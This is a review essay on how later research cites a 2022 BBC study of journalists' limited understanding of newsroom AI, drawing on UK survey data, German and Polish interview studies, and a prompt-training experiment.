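Researchers have mostly cited the 2022 article for the phrase "intelligibility problem", or for the gap between newsroom technology and journalists' understanding of it. The four citing works below all treat the problem as established, and none repeats the BBC interviews. Studies that asked other journalists similar questions test the argument better.

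### What later works take from the article

In the book edited by D'Arma and colleagues, Rahman writes that few journalists understand how AI tools are engineered or even know how to use them proficiently and ethically. Rahman blames this "intelligibility problem" on proprietary tools, a lack of training, and unequal access within both developed and developing economies.

Jones and colleagues also describe two of the items on Rahman's list, secrecy and poor training. They could not show the third, unequal access between economies, because they studied one rich broadcaster. Rahman leaves out their point that AI is hidden inside ordinary software, so a journalist may not know there is anything to understand.

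That omission affects the remedies Rahman proposes. He wants open-source AI with publicly available data sets and algorithms, and suggests taxing the largest technology companies to help pay for AI as a public service. Both measures might make newsrooms less dependent on suppliers, but neither would help a reporter who didn't realise that her transcription button used AI.

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed about 200 works to ask who holds editorial authority once newsrooms adopt AI. By authority they mean the right to decide what to publish, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They cite the article in a passage on newsrooms' dependence on technology platforms, where they argue that opaque systems narrow editorial judgement and so create an intelligibility problem. On this reading, the problem is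 caused mainly by suppliers rather than journalists. Jones, Jones and Luger moved towards the same view in their later chapter on power, but their fourteen interviews are weak evidence for it, because they show what journalists understood, not who made the decisions.

The review also describes a risk that barely existed at the time of the BBC interviews. Language models can imitate an outlet's house style, and an editor has usually checked newsroom text written in that style. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that journalists may therefore assume the model's text also meets the outlet's standards. If they are right, the BBC's plan for a model that rewrites local copy in BBC style could make errors look more trustworthy. The better the model imitated the BBC, the more a subeditor would be inclined to trust a sentence wrongly stating that Kerr paid a bribe.

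A study of Polish journalism students, *I know but I Imagine… Algorithmic Stories on the Borderline of Journalism*, cites the article for two claims. The first is that newsrooms are handing decision-making, interpretation and judgement to machines. The BBC research is weak evidence for this, because many of the tools it identified were for transcription, translation or audience measurement. The second is that news technology has changed faster than journalists' understanding of it, and that rumour and folk theories fill the gap. This is much closer to what the BBC interviewees said.

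Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, cite the article for the idea that untrained journalists struggle to make sense of opaque systems. They contrast this with their own interviews with local journalists in Germany, who were optimistic about what AI would be able to do for them. I see no conflict between the two, because people are often optimistic about things they do not understand.

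### Is AI still "nowhere"?

The strongest evidence that journalists overlook the AI they use comes from a survey that does not cite the article. For *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) surveyed 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. When first asked how often they used AI in their journalistic work, 36% said never. The survey then listed 31 tasks, such as transcription and headline writing, and only 16% said they had never used AI for any of them.

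Dropouts alone cannot explain the fall in reported non-use. Only 55 people left between the two questions, so even if all of them were non-users, about 150 other journalists must have first reported no use and then reported some.

Thurman and colleagues think the list probably helped people to remember. That would explain the answers of someone who had tried a translation tool once, months earlier. It is less convincing for daily use, which rose from 11% to 27%, because people don't usually forget what they do every day. The most common daily task was checking grammar and copy-editing, at 14%. I suspect many of these journalists remembered the software but had not thought of it as AI. The survey's definition of AI also included automation that follows fixed rules, so some respondents may have counted an ordinary spellchecker.

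Twenty percent of the journalists surveyed also did not know how far their main outlet had integrated AI. The Reuters Institute's 60% figure for newsroom integration comes from this survey but excludes them. When they are included, the share reporting any integration falls to about 48%.

The Polish students show that knowing about chatbots does not remove the problem. The researchers interviewed 41 of them in May and June 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Asked about AI in Polish media, many began with some version of "I know little" or "I have no idea". One nevertheless said that AI was "used literally everywhere, in every possible way". The BBC journalists said much the same. However, the students were describing the country's media in general, which most people would find harder than describing their own tools. The researchers also recruited them through one another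 at a single private university, so the students may have shared the same lectures and the same gaps in knowledge.

The researchers partly attribute the students' readiness to give examples to overconfidence. I am not persuaded, because many students marked their examples as assumptions. The BBC journalists may also have known that they were guessing, which would be much safer than being falsely certain.

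By 2025, at least some AI had become easy to notice. One of the German journalists complained to Cifliku and Heuer, "Every program now has a button with AI, nobody asked for". But a reporter can't tell from a button like this what happens to her recording when she presses it.

Journalists can also hide their own use of AI. Another German journalist described colleagues praising his headlines when ChatGPT had written them. In the UK survey, story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but only eighth among the uses they had noticed at their main outlet. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling co-workers that they use AI. If they don't, an editor might recognise every approved AI tool and still not know that AI had shaped the story she was editing. The 2022 article was about AI hidden by suppliers and designers,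 and its remedies help less with AI use that journalists don't disclose.

### Has use grown faster than understanding?

The survey shows that AI use was already common among UK journalists in late 2024, when 56% used it for at least one task every week. For transcription or captions, 49% used it at least monthly, compared with 22% for story research and 10% for first drafts of articles. The survey is now two years old, and a single survey cannot measure growth.

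It is harder to say how much they understood. Thurman and colleagues gave respondents six statements to mark true or false, including "deep learning is a type of machine learning". About 26% got at least five right, which put them in the high-knowledge group. Someone guessing at random would do this about 11% of the time. Five of the six statements were true, so a respondent who marked them all "true" would also have joined that group. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of intelligibility in Jones and colleagues' sense, because a reporter can know what deep learning is without knowing that her transcription tool often gets surnames wrong.

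Averaged across seven ethical risks, from inaccuracy to plagiarism, 74% of the group with high knowledge on the quiz were strongly or extremely concerned, compared with 67% of the low-knowledge group. Journalists who used AI daily were less concerned (58%) than those who said they never used it (75%). On accuracy alone, 62% of daily users were concerned, compared with 84% of those who said they never used AI.

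So experience with AI does not seem to replace learning about it. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025) offer one explanation in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*: familiarity can lower people's sense of risk and make them trust their own handling of a tool more, whether or not they know how it works. But the cause could run the other way, with less worried journalists choosing to use AI more. Daily users may also be right to worry less, if they have learned to use AI only for jobs where its mistakes are easy to catch.

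Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska also offer a thought experiment about three newsrooms: one where journalists work without AI, one where they share the work with it, and one where they hand most of the work over to it. From the first to the third, journalists have less control over the result and the process becomes less transparent, but in all three a human still has to answer for what is published. The thought experiment illustrates why journalists' lack of understanding becomes a bigger problem as they use AI more, even if they understand it no less than before.

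Only 32% of journalists said their outlet provided AI training. The figure was 50% at outlets belonging to large groups and 14% at independent ones, which fits Rahman's point about unequal access, at least within one rich country. Journalists at publicly owned outlets were more likely than those at commercial ones to report training (57% against 29%) and guidelines on most of the issues in the survey (about 70% against about 40%). Only 70 journalists at publicly owned outlets answered the training question, so the training gap is imprecise. But if the intelligibility problem is worse in public service media, the reason is unlikely to be that they provide less training and fewer guidelines than the commercial press, at least in Britain.

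The survey's sample may also be skewed. The researchers invited 18,263 randomly selected journalists, and the response rate may have been as low as 5.5%. Those who replied were older and more often male than journalists in the 2021 census. The researchers suspect that interest in the topic partly influenced who took part. If so, the true levels of use and knowledge may be lower than they report.

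Cifliku and Heuer describe partial understanding in more detail. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany, who had an average of nineteen years in the profession. Most used AI to brainstorm, summarise, and write or polish text. They rarely used it to collect or analyse data, and many said they lacked the skill or confidence to do such work at all.

The study's title comes from an interviewee who thought other journalists expected too much of AI. Cifliku and Heuer conclude nearly the opposite, that local journalists don't know everything it can do. These can both be true, since a reporter may believe a fact that a chatbot invented and never think of asking it to sort 300 police press releases by street. The 2022 article mostly warns about misuse and lost control, but missing useful applications is also a problem, and it may matter more to a local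 paper with four reporters than to the BBC.

### Does this research neglect the technology itself?

In a review for *Digital Journalism*, Schjøtt (2025) argues that research on AI in journalism has paid too little attention to the technology itself, a criticism that applies to nearly all the work described so far. Schjøtt calls for a "material and epistemological turn", which would mean studying how particular systems work and what kind of knowledge they produce, as well as what journalists think of them.

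The BBC study looks open to this criticism because neither its documents nor its interviews show how a given tool behaves. Researchers can show that journalists are unsure about a tool without testing it, but it is much harder to show that they are wrong. If a reporter guesses that her transcription software is unreliable with local names, for example, researchers would have to test the software before calling her guess a misunderstanding.

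The best reply is that testing the tool would not be enough either. Two reporters can use the same software, with the same error rate, and run very different risks if only one of them replays the audio. Jones and colleagues were interested in that difference, which a benchmark would not measure. I think the criticism and the reply are both right, and that a good study would test the tool and observe people using it.

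Cifliku and Heuer built two prototypes for gathering data from the web. With the first, a journalist demonstrates a task once, for instance by clicking through a list of pages and selecting the text she wants. The system turns her actions into a diagram that she can check and edit, then repeats them. With the second, she types a request and the software determines the steps. In principle, the first should be easier to understand, because she can see and change every step.

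Some interviewees liked seeing an AI's reasoning, but not everyone wanted to. One said "I would trust the machine" and compared it to a laptop, which works even though the interviewee doesn't know how. A busy reporter may not inspect a system even if its designer has made that possible. The journalists were reacting to scripted videos, though, and none tried the prototypes on a real story. A journalist who had just published a wrong number might be more interested in how the AI produced it.

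### Does training improve journalists' work?

Jones and colleagues recommend building AI literacy, and almost every later study ends with a call for more training, but there is little evidence that training works. Bashardoust and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, ran a field experiment in which journalists wrote short texts with a language model before and after training in how to write better prompts. An expert judged the texts for accuracy, and readers rated their quality.

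The short training course did not reliably produce better copy. Afterwards, the journalists felt more expert but found the model less helpful. The effect on accuracy depended on how difficult the task was, and readers' ratings improved on some measures of quality but not others.

The result is less discouraging for the intelligibility argument. A journalist who thinks less of a tool after using it may have learned something true about it, and may be more willing to refuse it next time. We cannot tell from the experiment whether this happened, since lower ratings could also reflect frustration with the extra work of prompting. The experiment also tested a narrow skill. Writing a good prompt helps with a chatbot, but not with an alert system that sends no alert or a transcription tool that takes no prompts.

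University teaching seems to have the same emphasis. The Polish study cites a review by Bhaskaran, Kashyap and Mishra (2024), who found that most research on teaching data journalism puts technical and management skills ahead of critical data literacy. Of the German journalists who discussed newsroom training, two found it helpful and two found it insufficient.

Cifliku and Heuer have the more modest goal that local journalists should know what is possible in theory, how to check it, and where the methods fail. They do not think every local journalist needs to become a data expert. The reporter with the planning story might do this in an afternoon by running a recording full of local surnames through her own transcription tool and counting how many it gets wrong.
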